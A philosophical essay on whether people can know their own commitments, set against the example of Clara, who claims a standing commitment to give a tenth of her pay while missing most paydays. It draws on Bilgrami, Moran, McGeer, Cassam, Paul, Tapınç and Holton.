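Baldwin agrees with Bilgrami that beliefs and intentions are commitments, but doubts that desires are. Thinking "I intend to go to New York, but I'm not going to go" is absurd, because the second half takes back what the first half commits the thinker to. But a man trying to give up smoking can think "I want another cigarette, but I'm not going to have one" without absurdity, because he can admit that he wants one without regarding this as any reason to smoke. Baldwin concludes that a desire commits a person only if she endorses it.

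Bilgrami replies that Baldwin is repeating Bilgrami's own view. Bilgrami had already said that the word "desire" is ambiguous, and his book discusses how people come to endorse their dispositions.

The reply seems fair, but it leaves a difficulty with cases like Clara's. She feels a warm wish to give whenever she reads a charity's letter, and she may mistake this feeling for an endorsement. To protect the authority thesis, Bilgrami would have to deny that anyone can sincerely make this mistake, and only the disputed step about sincerity supports that denial.

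Baldwin also suggests that in Bilgrami's theory a sincere avowal creates the state it avows, somewhat as a minister marries a couple by pronouncing them married. Bilgrami rejects this reading. He says avowals appear in only one of his arguments, and that neither the commitment nor the belief about it comes first. He had called his view "constitutive" mainly to contrast it with the idea that we perceive our own minds, and he admits the word may have misled people. So he can't defend Clara by saying that she creates her commitment whenever she announces it.

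Normore argues against transparency, the claim that people know their own commitments. It seems to him that he has commitments to his family that he never undertook, and others that he undertook but does not acknowledge. He adds that people are also committed to what follows logically from their commitments. A woman who thinks that it is wrong to hurt any animal that feels pain, and that lobsters feel pain, is committed to thinking that it is wrong to hurt lobsters, even if she has never put these thoughts together.

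Bilgrami calls this point perceptive and largely accepts it. He distinguishes what a person is committed to from her commitments. The woman is committed to a view about lobsters, but it does not become one of her commitments until she acknowledges it. He restricts the word this way because he connects commitments with responsibility, and he thinks it would be unjustified to resent people for everything that follows from their beliefs.

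This account handles the lobster example better than the family example. Chang's example of the woman who has gradually built her life around Harry shows the problem. If someone told her that she had been neglecting him, she might well accept the criticism and try to treat him better, though she has never thought of herself as committed to him. She would then meet Bilgrami's condition for having a commitment, and he could deny that she has one only by also requiring her to acknowledge it. It seems more natural to say that she is committed and has not noticed.

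Even if Normore is right about this, the authority thesis could still hold, because it concerns the commitments people believe they have. Jackman points out that it also doesn't cover what people think they *don't* believe. So someone who says he no longer cares about his father could be mistaken even if the thesis is true.

### Moore's paradox

Peter Baumann defends a similar thesis about beliefs without relying on sincerity or criticism. His argument starts from G. E. Moore's paradox. It sounds absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", though the sentence could easily be true, since people are often unaware that it is raining. McGlynn (2019), in *Suspicious Minds*, explains that the absurdity disappears if the sentence is about someone else or about the past. "It was raining, but I didn't believe it" is an ordinary remark. Thinking the original sentence is as odd as saying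 it, so the absurdity doesn't come only from rules about what people should tell each other.

The paradox has a second form, "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't". Here a person claims a belief and says that it is false, whereas in the first form she denies having a belief that she appears to express.

Baumann (2017), in *If You Believe You Believe, You Believe*, relies on the second form. In one of his examples, Mary believes that she believes justice is the highest virtue. He argues that she must at some time have had this belief in mind, if only unconsciously. While she had it in mind, she could not have ignored the question of whether justice *is* the highest virtue, just as nobody can think that President McKinley was assassinated and ignore the question of whether he is dead. So at that time she accepted that justice is the highest virtue, rejected it, or left the question open.

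If Mary rejected the claim that justice is the highest virtue, she would be thinking "I believe that justice is the highest virtue, but it isn't". Baumann argues that nobody can think this. Taking an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, he says that I can mistrust another person's belief by comparing it with what I believe, but I have no independent standpoint from which to mistrust my own. If Mary left the question open, she would be thinking "I believe it, but for me it is unsettled", which also involves mistrusting her own belief. She must therefore accept the claim, so her belief about herself is true. Baumann argues that it stays true when she isn't consciously thinking about it, because whatever disposes her to think that she believes the claim also disposes her to believe the claim.

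The argument doesn't work for someone who believes that she *lacks* a belief, and Baumann doesn't claim that it does. A person can irrationally think "I've won the lottery, but I don't believe it". She isn't mistrusting any belief she takes herself to have.

McGlynn is not discussing Baumann, but he raises a doubt that applies to this argument. He agrees that beliefs like "I believe it, but it isn't so" are deeply irrational, but finds it surprising that they should be impossible. He is satisfied with a simpler explanation of the irrationality. Anyone who believes such a sentence believes that it isn't so, and the sentence can be true only if she also believes that it is so. She can easily see that her belief could be true only if she had contradictory beliefs. If McGlynn is right, Mary might reject the claim about justice, irrationally believe that she accepts it, and be wrong about herself.

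Baumann's treatment of a man who has lost his faith also shows how little his thesis guarantees. Jack grew up in a very religious family and moved to a big city, where he slowly stopped believing in God without noticing. When asked, he says that of course he still believes, but after thinking about it for a while, he takes this back. His first answer seems false. Baumann replies that Jack briefly regained his belief when he gave that answer and lost it again when he reflected.

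A belief can perhaps come back for half a minute, but a commitment, in the sense of a lasting stand, cannot be that brief. If Jack had said he was still committed to his church, we would want to know whether he had any tendency to stay in it when that was inconvenient. He could not acquire such a tendency merely by answering a question.

In any case, a similar argument about commitments would prove less. It may be absurd for Clara to think "I am committed to giving a tenth, but there is no point in anyone's giving it", so perhaps she cannot believe that she is committed without approving of giving. But "I am committed to giving a tenth, and I know I won't manage it this month" is an intelligible confession of weakness. The paradox therefore shows at most that Clara is in favour of giving when she believes she is committed to it, and she could be in favour of it all her life without being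 committed.

### Coliva's restriction

Annalisa Coliva accepts much of Bilgrami's view but claims less for it. *Self-knowledge and commitments* (Coliva 2009) already limited her explanation of authority to certain mental states. *Précis* (Coliva 2018), a summary of her later book, gives the strongest kind of authority only to attitudes that people form by deliberating. Someone who weighs the reasons and concludes "I intend to do it" can form the intention by making that judgement, which makes the judgement true.

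People have no such authority about their deep-seated dispositions, which they usually infer from their behavior. They also lack it about love and envy, and may need another person to help them interpret their feelings. *Self-knowledge* (Coliva 2004) quotes the scene in Jane Austen's *Emma* in which Emma's dismay that Harriet might marry Mr Knightley makes her realize that she loves him. Coliva's thesis therefore doesn't cover much of what Helm counts as caring about someone. For example, a husband might have authority about his decision to put his wife first but not about whether he loves her.

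Coliva follows Bilgrami in treating self-deception as a conflict between a commitment and a disposition. In an example from her book, which McGlynn quotes, Jane knows that her husband Jim is truthful but searches his pockets and lingers over the incoming messages on his laptop. After a friend tells her about Freud, she thinks, "I do believe that Jim is unfaithful to me, but he is not." Coliva finds nothing paradoxical in this, because "believe" refers here to a disposition that Jane has discovered in herself. McGlynn thinks Jane's sentence still sounds odd, while "I did believe that Jim is unfaithful" does not. If he is right, the two senses of "believe" are harder to separate in ordinary speech than Coliva and Bilgrami suggest.

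Coliva also sets a limit that Bilgrami does not. If a person's conduct systematically contradicts what she says about herself, her statements may become irrelevant, even mere noise. On this view, if Clara's conduct contradicted her avowal enough, the avowal might not be worth calling true or false. Coliva had argued earlier that self-deception can't be the norm, because we credit people with understanding words like "belief" only when what they say about themselves generally fits what they do. This gives us good reason to trust most people about most of their beliefs, but it doesn't show that Clara is right about her giving.

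Winokur (2024), in *How to commit to commissive self-knowledge*, offers another explanation of why some beliefs about oneself are secure. When a person believes something on the basis of her considered judgement, and reflectively endorses that belief, her belief that she holds it involves tendencies to draw the same conclusions as the belief itself. Winokur is writing about beliefs, but the idea can be tried on Clara's case. If her belief that she is committed were secure in this way, she would plan her holidays and rent on nine tenths of her pay. If she plans on all of it, she may still believe that she is committed, but only in the way that she might believe it of a neighbour, and that belief has no special protection against being false.

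The restriction that matters most for Clara is that Coliva's thesis covers only the decision that forms an intention, not later reports of it. Coliva gives an example in *First-Personal Self-Knowledge*, in a discussion that followed a blog post. She imagines noticing that her son is behaving oddly and deciding "I intend to take him for lunch just the two of us". She forms the intention by making this judgement. When she later remembers it and reasons that she will have to find a quiet restaurant, she is reporting her intention, presumably from memory.

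Five years after she may have decided to give away a tenth of her income, Clara tells a colleague that she is committed to doing so. She is reporting a commitment she remembers, or thinks she remembers, rather than deliberating, and Coliva's thesis gives her no special authority about whether she still holds it. If she weighed the reasons next payday and decided to give a tenth from then on, she would have authority about the intention she formed at that moment. But neither Coliva nor Bilgrami would simply take her word on whether she was also prepared to keep that intention through the winter, because that is a question about her dispositions.

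## Can reflection create the commitment it reports?

When Clara tells her colleague that she is committed to giving a tenth, she is reporting from memory. She could instead sit down on payday, think about whether giving is worthwhile, and say what she concludes. Some philosophers hold that people normally know their own beliefs by thinking about the world rather than about themselves, and that this thinking can produce the attitude they report. If this also worked for commitments, Clara could make her claim true just by thinking honestly about charity.

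### Looking at the world to learn one's own mind

Suppose someone asks a woman whether she thinks there will be a third world war. Gareth Evans pointed out in 1982 that she will attend to exactly the same things, such as armies and treaties, as she would if the question were simply whether there will be one. She does not search her mind for an opinion about war. This is the transparency method, which answers a question about one's own attitude by considering the attitude's object. (It is not what Bilgrami means by "transparency".)

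It is puzzling that the woman can learn what she believes by considering armies and treaties, which are not facts about her. Richard Moran's explanation is that she is making up her mind. Concluding that war is unlikely is enough to make her believe it. If her conclusion didn't settle what she believed, it would be hard to say what she had been doing when she deliberated. She can't believe whatever she likes, but her belief is up to her in the sense that it depends on what she takes the reasons to be.

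This would help explain two features of self-knowledge described in *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025). People's beliefs about their own minds seem more likely to amount to knowledge than their other beliefs, and people often form these beliefs by a method that nobody else can use in the same way. Clara's sister can find out whether a charity wastes money, but she can't learn from that what Clara believes about it.

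Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that the method may generate a new belief instead of revealing one that the person already had. If a man is asked whether he believes the council should close the swimming pool, he may form an opinion on the spot. That answer would not tell his wife what he thought about the pool when he voted last May. Gertler concludes that the method does not give people knowledge of the beliefs they hold while they are thinking about something else. This matters for Clara because she says she has been committed for five years.

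### Clara considers whether giving is worthwhile

Clara asks herself whether she is committed to giving away a tenth of her pay. Following the method, she considers whether giving a tenth is worthwhile. She thinks about what the money would do for a family without clean water and about the restaurant meals she would give up. She concludes that giving a tenth is clearly worthwhile and reports that she is committed to it.

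When Clara reaches her conclusion, she forms a belief about giving. If Moran is right, she can be confident that she now has this belief, even if she didn't have it an hour ago. But it doesn't follow that she is committed to giving. She could reach the same conclusion about nursing without being committed to becoming a nurse, which was Frankfurt's point against Watson.

She would do better to ask a question closer to the commitment itself.

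| What Clara asks | What she has if she honestly answers yes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Is giving a tenth worthwhile? | A belief about giving | Whether she should be the one to do it |
| Ought I to give a tenth? | A judgement about what she should do | Whether she will decide to do it |
| Shall I give a tenth from now on? | An intention | Whether the intention will last through a bad month |
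| Would I keep giving if I badly wanted the money? | A prediction about herself | Whether the prediction is right |

The method works best on the third question. Clara makes a decision by answering it, and Sarah Paul argues that people ordinarily learn what they intend from their own decisions. The fourth question is different, because however long she thinks about clean water, she won't find out what she would do in a month when the car breaks down. She is committed only if her answer to the third question is honest and her answer to the fourth is true.

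Moran is cautious about extending the method from belief to other attitudes. A man can ask whether he resents his brother and whether his brother has done anything to deserve resentment, and the answers may differ. Moran treats agreement between them as something we expect of a rational person, and sometimes as an achievement.

### The deliberator and the observer

In Moran's view, a person can take two stances towards her own mind. As a deliberator, she asks what to believe, want or do, and her answer settles the matter. As an observer, she asks what she actually believes or wants, and looks for evidence, much as she would with someone else.

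The stances diverge in the case of a woman in psychoanalysis who is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. The analyst's interpretations and her own behaviour convince her that she has this attitude. Yet when she thinks about the parent, she doesn't conclude that the parent abandoned her, so she can report the attitude but can't avow it. Moran thinks that better evidence would not cure her, because even if she could read her own mind telepathically, she would still be describing her anger as she might describe a stranger's. He borrows Wittgenstein's remark that we say "I hope you'll come" and not "I believe I hope you'll come". A guest who heard the second sentence would feel unwelcome, even if the speaker were certain of having the hope.

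Clara has the opposite problem. She can easily avow her commitment, but the evidence is against it. She is closer to Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who has sincerely resolved to stop but finds, when he approaches the gaming table, that the resolution no longer holds him back. He had relied on it as if it were a barrier that would stay up without him. Moran says he is looking for strength in the wrong place. The resolution is only as strong as his hold on his reasons for quitting, so he has to go back to those reasons and resolve again.

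The gambler can evade responsibility in either stance. He can dismiss his history of broken resolutions by announcing that he has put it behind him, or he can use it as an excuse, saying that whether he gambles tonight is an empirical question on which his wife's guess is as good as his. Clara does the first if she tells her sister to forget the last five years, and the second if she says that she has always been hopeless with money and they will just have to see.

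Moran's theory therefore supports Clara less than she might hope. He holds that a speaker doesn't infer an avowal from evidence but is still accountable to the evidence when making it. If other people depend on what a man really thinks and know that he vacillates, they can reasonably ask him to consider his record before he speaks. In Elizabeth Anscombe's example, "I am going to bed at midnight" expresses an intention rather than a prediction from past bedtimes. The speaker may still turn out to be wrong, and Moran adds that he can't defend himself by saying that he never keeps such resolutions but is going to bed at midnight all the same.

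### Making a self-ascription true afterwards

Victoria McGeer, in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* (2007), agrees with Moran that people have authority about their own minds because they help to form them, but she thinks he stops too early. Judging that something is true is not enough for fully believing it, because a belief is a complex set of dispositions to think, speak, feel and act. A trainee pilot may judge that she should trust her instruments over her bodily sense that the plane is level. Under stress she may follow that sense anyway, so she is wise to have a warning buzzer or an attentive co-pilot.

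In McGeer's account, people make their self-ascriptions true partly by regulating themselves afterwards. They use what they have said as a reminder or a resolution. When someone points out that their conduct doesn't fit, they can explain, apologize, take back what they said or behave differently. For example, a man who says he isn't angry with his neighbour can stop slamming the gate.

Moran allows that people can train or manipulate themselves into an attitude, but he denies that this expresses their rational authority over it. An attitude acquired this way is "inflicted on me, even if I am the one inflicting it". McGeer replies by citing other characters from *Middlemarch*.

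The Reverend Farebrother knows he is weak. He secretly loves Mary Garth but has pleaded with her on behalf of Fred Vincy, a charming but irresponsible young man whom she will marry only if he reforms. When Fred is tempted back to gambling, Farebrother sees that he could have Mary if he kept quiet and let Fred ruin himself. He tells Fred this, explaining that he could think of no better way to hold himself to his earlier, better intention than to confess. McGeer sees no failure of agency here, because Farebrother has judged what he ought to do, knows that the judgement may not hold, and gets help from the person with the most to lose.

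Nicholas Bulstrode, a rich evangelical banker, never needs such help, because his attitudes and actions follow his conclusions at once. He reasons that money does most good in the hands of God's servant, and so justifies profiting from stolen goods and, eventually, letting a servant mismanage the care of a sick man who could expose him. Eliot describes him as a man whose "desires had been stronger than his theoretic beliefs", rather than a coarse hypocrite. McGeer concludes that attitudes that fall smoothly into line with a person's reasoning may be a sign of self-deception.

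Moran could fairly answer that Bulstrode deliberates badly, since his need to be important determines the result in advance. But Bulstrode can't detect this by deliberating again, because the same need will determine that result too. He has to look at himself as he would look at another banker. Moran's view is close to McGeer's here, because he also thinks that people need both stances. McGeer also recognizes the opposite danger. When Fred tells Mary that he will never be good for anything unless she says she loves him, he treats his own character as something for her to deal with.

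McGeer's account suits commitments well because commitments are supposed to guide later conduct, but it raises a question about timing. Suppose Clara says in January that she is committed and keeps to it from March. Her conduct in March can't make the January statement true retroactively. If she already had a strong tendency in January to bring her conduct into line, the statement may have been true when she made it, and her conduct in March is evidence for it. If she acquired that tendency in February after a row with her sister, the statement was false in January, but it would be true if she repeated it in March. The 54 missed paydays suggest that in the past she lacked the tendency or had a weak one.

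(McGeer remarks that what Bilgrami calls commitments are more like her "judgements". On that reading, Bilgrami and McGeer could agree that Clara has judged that she should give, and differ over whether to call this a commitment.)

### Inferring what one values

Quassim Cassam argues in *Knowing Yourself*, a draft chapter of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, that people learn about their values and character by inference. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he complains that philosophers often write as if people were *homo philosophicus*, a supremely rational creature. Real people's beliefs and desires have many kinds of causes and are often not what they should be. Concluding that giving is worthwhile might tell *homo philosophicus* what she values, but Clara is not that rational, so the same conclusion may not tell her what she values.

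Cassam gives the example of Woody, who is fastidious. Woody can notice that he feels dismay when he pictures his teenagers' bedrooms, that remembering an untidy desk bothers him, and that he often thinks a job is only done properly if he does it himself. From these thoughts and feelings he can infer that he cares about order, and then that he is fastidious. He can't find this out by considering whether tidiness is a good thing. That method also fails for a man who sincerely says that race shouldn't matter but feels solidarity only with people of his own race. His opinion is correct and his conduct may be impeccable, but he is still what Cassam calls an instinctive racist.

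In an early diary, the British politician Tony Benn asked himself, "Am I a socialist?" Cassam thinks that Benn was asking about his values, and that to answer he had to consider what he wanted to want and whether he tended to explain events as a socialist would. Listing the socialist doctrines he accepted would not have been enough, and neither would looking only at how he lived. Friedrich Engels drank heavily and enjoyed luxury, but hardly anyone would deny that he was a socialist.

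Cassam also discusses the narrator of Marcel Proust's novel, who compares the mediocre pleasures Albertine gives him with the richer ones she prevents, and concludes he no longer loves her. When he hears that she has left, he is in anguish. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks his suffering is itself the knowledge that he loves her. Cassam takes it to be evidence of love, since people can also feel anguish when they lose someone they merely depend on. On either reading, the narrator went wrong by thinking about Albertine's merits when he wanted to know whether he loved her.

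Clara could follow Cassam's advice by noticing what goes through her mind on payday. If the tenth never occurs to her, or if she feels only relief when a charity's letter turns out to be a receipt, that is evidence that she lacks the commitment. Inferring her commitment from such evidence is a better method than thinking about clean water, but it doesn't make her more honest. She will still select and interpret the evidence herself, and she has been misreading her bank record for years. Cassam acknowledges that repression and self-deception can defeat even a very clever person.

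### When words and deeds do not match

Naomi Kloosterboer defends avowal against philosophers who would replace it with this kind of self-interpretation. When a woman says that she cares about a friend, she is committing herself to staying true to the friendship as well as predicting how she will behave. If her actions don't match her words, she may be wrong about herself, but she may also be right and have failed to keep her commitment, or she may have changed her mind.

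Her conduct alone will not always show which it is. If a man gets up to make green tea and comes back with lapsang souchong, someone has to ask him whether he made a mistake or changed his mind. Feelings also need interpretation. In an example from Krista Lawlor, Katherine wonders whether she wants another child, and notices something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. Kloosterboer points out that Katherine might just be having a bad day. To decide what the envy means, she has to consider what matters to her, so she is no longer merely observing herself.

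Kloosterboer adds that people often can't tell beforehand what a commitment will require. When Joan says that she wants to spend her life with David, she can't yet know how much quarrelling such a life can contain, or what she will make of his growing fondness for long walks alone. She finds out by trying to live with him, and partly decides as she goes along.

This is persuasive about Joan, but it does little to support Clara's claim, because a tenth is an exact amount. She could claim an exception for months when she is short of money, but not for 54 months out of 60. Kloosterboer thinks that caring requires some minimum of engagement, so avowal alone isn't enough. If someone neglects a thing, feels no regret and answers no criticism, Kloosterboer thinks it becomes meaningless to say that she is committed to it and failing. She also says that a person has to work out the meaning of her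 failures with other people, so Clara's sister has a say in what Clara's failures mean.

The argument also has a gap. Katherine may need to take some things seriously as a deliberator before she can interpret anything, but it doesn't follow that she must avow the desire she is asking about. A friend who knows Clara well might correctly conclude that she isn't committed, and Clara might accept this on the friend's evidence. Kloosterboer's point is more convincing as a claim about what comes next, because Clara can't become committed by collecting evidence about herself and at some stage has to take a stand.

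### What "thereby" can mean

One might say that Clara believes she is committed and is thereby committed. "Thereby" could mean here either that her belief constitutes the commitment or that it helps to cause it. A chess player who checkmates her opponent thereby wins the game, since checkmate constitutes the win and nothing further has to happen. A man who drinks coffee at midnight may thereby keep himself awake, but the coffee only helps to cause his wakefulness, and the caffeine still has to take effect.

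A few beliefs about oneself partly constitute the state they are about. Moran's example is a husband whose marriage is to some extent a failure because he sees it as one. Similarly, a woman who begins to doubt whether she trusts her friend already trusts him a little less. Moran notices that this works in only one direction, since a single doubt spoils wholeheartedness but believing that one has no reservations doesn't remove any. Clara can't become wholehearted by believing that she is, although questioning her commitment would make her slightly less wholehearted, perhaps by no more than a passing thought.

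The belief might still help cause the commitment. William James imagined a climber who has to leap across a gap and is more likely to succeed if he believes he can. The climber's belief is about a leap he hasn't made yet, but Clara believes she is already committed. If she isn't, her belief is false now, even if it helps her become committed by next winter.

Several things have to happen before Clara's false belief can come true. Suppose a colleague mentions his standing order to a charity, and Clara thinks that someone as committed as she is ought to have one, so she sets one up. In February her rent goes up and she is tempted to cancel, but she thinks that would be unlike her, so she gives up the gym instead. By the autumn she is planning her holidays on nine tenths of her pay, and her sister has started asking after the charity. At some point that year, though nobody could say exactly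 when, she acquired the tendencies that make up a commitment. Her false belief contributed because she used it as a standard for her actions. If the commitment is now real, it should also survive a period in which she doesn't think of herself as generous.

The same belief could have stopped her from setting up the standing order in the first place, because she might have thought that someone as committed as she is doesn't need one. A person who thinks she is already committed has no reason to try to become so. Sartre's gambler gets into trouble this way because he trusts his resolution to carry him along, whereas Farebrother, who has a low opinion of himself, takes precautions.

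Whether the belief helps or hinders therefore depends largely on what Clara thinks it requires of her. If she thinks she still owes any payment she misses on payday, the belief gives her a motive to pay. But if she treats the belief as a settled fact about her character, she can see a missed payment as an exception and miss the next one without guilt too.

### Acquiring a value

Clara doesn't need a false belief to become committed. In *Aspiration*, Agnes Callard (2018) describes how people deliberately acquire new values. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. For now the music bores her, and she may have to promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony.

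Callard calls the student's reasons for listening "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value she can't yet fully appreciate. The student isn't listening for the chocolate, since she would then eat it at home, and she has too faint an idea of what there is to love in the music to be listening purely for love of it. She knows that her present grasp is inadequate and expects to understand later why the effort was worth making. Callard distinguishes her from someone who is merely ambitious, such as a student who wants a high grade and already fully understands what is good about it.

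This explains why the transparency method is of limited use to people who are still changing. If the student asks herself whether the symphony is beautiful, she may honestly answer that her teacher says so but that she mostly hears noise. She can learn from this answer that she doesn't yet love the music, but not that she is working towards loving it. Moran describes a person who has the attitude as soon as she reaches a conclusion, which leaves out the months in between. Callard thinks that people come to value new things through a long process, and that no single decision can replace it.

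Helm's executive Martin is in the same position as the student, and he doesn't claim to care about his daughter's football yet. Clara could say just as accurately that she would like to become a person who gives a tenth, and that she has made a poor start. But the student welcomes correction because she knows she is missing something, whereas Clara has avoided correction for years. Calling herself an aspiring giver would be accurate only if she was also doing something to become one. Otherwise she would be replacing one false belief about herself with another that is harder to disprove, since there is no set date by which an aspiring giver should have called the bank.

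## What conduct shows about a commitment

On 54 of her last 60 paydays, Clara failed to give away a tenth of her pay. Her sister takes this as proof that Clara was never committed to doing so. Clara answers that she remembers deciding to do it, one evening five years ago, and has just been bad at keeping to it. Sarah Paul's account of intention gives Clara some support, but Merve Rumeysa Tapınç's reply to Paul gives her sister rather more.

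### Knowing an intention by deciding

In *The transparency of intention*, Paul (2015) holds that people can know what they intend by consciously deciding what to do. They can't always learn it by considering what they have most reason to do, because they often intend something else. A drunk may know that he is going on a bender tonight although he thinks it will damage his health and career. A shopper facing twenty identical tins of soup has no more reason to take one than another, but she settles on one and knows which she will take.

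Paul treats a decision as a conscious event and an intention as a state that may last for years. Someone who decides to build a squirrel house undertakes to get some wood at some point and not to do anything that would make building it impossible. Having undertaken this normally amounts to intending to build it. If he later sees reasons for and against building it and wonders why he has this plan, remembering that he decided on it can be enough for him to keep it. Paul therefore allows people to rely on their memories of deciding, as Clara relies on hers.

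Like McGeer, Paul thinks that a person can judge something without believing it, as when a conductor judges that women and men are equally musical but hires far more men than he would if the players auditioned behind a screen. But someone who doesn't carry out a decision has usually just changed her mind, so it seldom follows that she never intended to carry it out. People can reasonably change their minds about what to do, though not about what is true, without learning anything new, because several options are usually reasonable. If Clara decided in January to give a tenth and spent the money on a coat in February, Paul would ordinarily say that she had intended to give it.

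This helps Clara less than it seems to. Even if Paul accepts that she intended to give on 60 separate occasions and changed her mind on 54 of them, those short intentions don't add up to the single stand she tells people she has had for five years.

### Zoe's lunches

In *Knowing Your Commitments in Action*, Tapınç (2025) accepts Paul's account of ordinary intentions but denies that it covers commitments. Someone who goes out to buy one skirt and comes home with another did intend to buy the first. But a man who says he is committed to writing a book, and drops it whenever a more interesting subject turns up, has probably mistaken a desire for a commitment. Tapınç defines a committed person as someone who has decided to do something, understands that she will be tempted not to, and aims to do whatever it takes to resist.

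Tapınç's main example is Zoe, who decides to become a vegan. Zoe knows that if she made herself a vegan lunch, she wouldn't go to the nearest restaurant for her favourite steak burger, but she keeps putting off making one. She also changes her mind whenever she wants to go out with friends who aren't vegans, which is often. After enough of this, she wonders whether she was ever committed or only wanted to look virtuous to her friends and colleagues.

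Tapınç thinks that a person who systematically fails to do something should infer that she isn't committed to doing it. The failures that count are regular ones that she could have foreseen and prevented. Zoe, for example, can foresee that she will want the burger, and she could prevent the failure by making lunch the night before. A speaker who misses his own talk because of a panic attack may have been quite determined to give it, but his failures begin to count if he has panic attacks every time and never tries therapy or extra practice.

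Clara does badly by this standard, because a standing order would have prevented nearly all her missed months and she has known this for years. *Knowing oneself in action* calls her mistake "epistemic irresponsibility", which means believing that one has a commitment on too little evidence, such as a conscious judgement or decision. The dissertation also describes an opposite failing, indifference, in people who know how they behave and don't care.

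Since other people can see most of this evidence, Tapınç concludes that we know our own commitments in much the same way we know other people's. If a chief executive says that inclusion is a priority but ignores the pay gap and keeps promoting the same sort of people, his staff can judge his commitment about as well as he can.

### Anna Karenina's decision

Paul and Tapınç both discuss Anna Karenina, the heroine of Leo Tolstoy's novel. In their version of her story, Anna thinks about what she is losing through her affair with Vronsky and decides to end it, but the affair continues after she sees him again.

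Paul first uses Anna Karenina to show how someone might make a decision without intending to carry it out. Anna's passion for Vronsky and her loathing of her husband may be so strong that she could hardly even try to end the affair. If so, she is wrong about what she intends. But Paul adds that most of us would say Anna intended to end it and either changed her mind at the last minute or kept putting it off, and that it is hard to find clear grounds for denying this.

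Tapınç denies that Anna ever had the commitment that ending her affair with Vronsky required, because she could easily have foreseen how she would feel when she met him and took no steps to avoid it. Tapınç also points to Anna's guilt, which she would hardly feel if something outside her control had driven her back to Vronsky.

Both philosophers allow that Anna may never have intended to leave, but they differ over what would show it. Paul looks at how strong Anna's desires were when she decided, while Tapınç looks mainly at what she did next. Suppose Anna had packed that evening and booked a seat on the morning train, and Vronsky had come to the door at midnight. Her passion would have been just as strong, but the packed bags would be a good reason to think she had been committed to leaving.

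Anna's guilt is poor evidence of whether she is committed to stopping. In Taylor's account, weak-willed people know that they are failing because they do have commitments, and Anna might feel guilty for this reason. But she might instead feel guilty about the adultery itself, which she could do without ever having decided to stop.

### Weakness or no commitment

One could object to Tapınç that Zoe is committed but weak. Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* describes two ways a man might go on eating meat while convinced that he should give it up. He might keep vowing to stop and give in each time to a rare steak, or he might say without embarrassment that he has never intended to stop. Holton would call him weak-willed only in the first case, because he thinks weakness of will consists in being too ready to abandon one's resolutions. Ginet's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, a review of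 Holton's book of that name, explains that a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to abandon the first when temptation comes. This is close to Calhoun's definition of commitment. If Zoe is like the man who keeps vowing, she must have made resolutions and then abandoned them.

Tapınç grants that a single lapse may be only weakness, and that an occasional lapse may even help a person keep going. But the point of a commitment is to resist weakness, so a long run of avoidable lapses counts against having one. Holton could agree, since a man who vows every Monday for a year to give up meat, and eats it again every Tuesday, may have made 52 resolutions without ever having a lasting commitment to give it up.

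He may also have gone on thinking throughout that year that he ought to give it up. According to *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Alfred Mele calls a judgement about what is best an evaluative commitment and a resolution an executive one. Zoe could keep an evaluative commitment to veganism all her life even if none of her executive commitments to it lasted a week.

Holton also suggests looking at whether a person seriously reconsiders a resolution, as well as how often she breaks it. Reminding oneself of a resolution leaves it in place, but seriously reconsidering it suspends it. If Zoe asks herself every lunchtime whether to be a vegan today, she has no resolution in force at lunchtime, even on the days when she answers yes. If she regards the question as settled and eats the burger anyway, she may still have the resolution she is breaking. Clara could ask herself whether, on payday,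 she thinks of the tenth as already committed or as money she might use in several ways.

Lapses can also have causes largely unrelated to the particular resolution. Reformed alcoholics are more likely to relapse when tired, anxious or depressed, and people in these states find all their resolutions harder to keep. Holton takes this as evidence for a separate faculty of will-power, though Ginet thinks it is unclear what would count as evidence for one. Whatever the explanation, if Zoe ate her burgers during a winter in which she also stopped exercising and fell behind at work, eating them is weaker evidence about her attitude to veganism than it would be in a good year.

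Tapınç says that when a person hasn't fully succeeded, what matters is the effort she put into resisting. But precautions seem to be better evidence of commitment than struggle is, because the best ways of resisting may take little effort. Holton describes experiments in which Walter Mischel and his colleagues told young children that they could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait for an adult to come in and get two. Children who could see the cookies did much worse. Some of the successful children covered their eyes, some sang to themselves, and one managed to take a nap. A sleeping child isn't struggling, and neither is a donor whose bank sends off a tenth of her pay before she sees it. Clara, however, could struggle with her conscience every month and never call the bank.

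### Losing the knowledge or losing the commitment

Zoe might concede that she no longer *knows* she is committed, but say that she may still be committed. Tapınç considers this objection, which holds that a person who sees herself failing should give up her belief about the commitment, not the commitment itself. Tapınç replies that a commitment is supposed to make a person think about how to get past her temptations. If she doesn't even begin to, it is hard to say that she still has a commitment or ever made one. Acting directly against the aim, as Zoe does when she orders the burger, is stronger evidence that she isn't committed than doing too little to achieve the aim.

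The reply is persuasive about the present, since someone who has stopped looking for ways to keep a commitment has probably stopped having it. It is weaker about the past, for the same reason as in Owen's case. If Zoe met Tapınç's definition on the day she decided, nothing she ate later can change that. Tapınç could treat the burgers as evidence that she never met it, or make later conduct part of the commitment. Tapınç hints at the second option in remarking that when people enter a relationship, there may not yet be a fact about whether they are committed to it. A couple who said at the altar that they were committed to each other would then be neither right nor wrong.

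Tapınç also mentions that half of marriages end in divorce, and asks how well people can know their other commitments if they know this one so poorly. But some of those couples may have been committed for years before their commitment faded, like the canvasser who drifted away from politics.

In a third case that Tapınç considers, someone who says he is committed to helping the poor starts an organisation that sends college students to build houses in poor areas. The students take work away from local builders, and the areas become poorer. It would be harsh to say that he was never committed to helping. Tapınç agrees, and distinguishes what a person consistently and deliberately does to pursue his aim from whether it works. The founder's efforts are serious and fit his aim as he understands it, so they support his claim to be committed even though they do harm.

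This seems right, but Tapınç adds that committed people pay attention to the effects of what they do, and that their mistakes about the means should not be their own fault. If the founder has a drawer full of unanswered letters from local builders, his commitment begins to look doubtful. He may be protecting a picture of himself, like Mr Casaubon, or he may be devoted to the poor but too stubborn to take advice. People can care a great deal about something and still be at fault for their mistakes about it, so the unanswered letters are a reason for suspicion but don't settle the question.

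### Clara's missed months in figures

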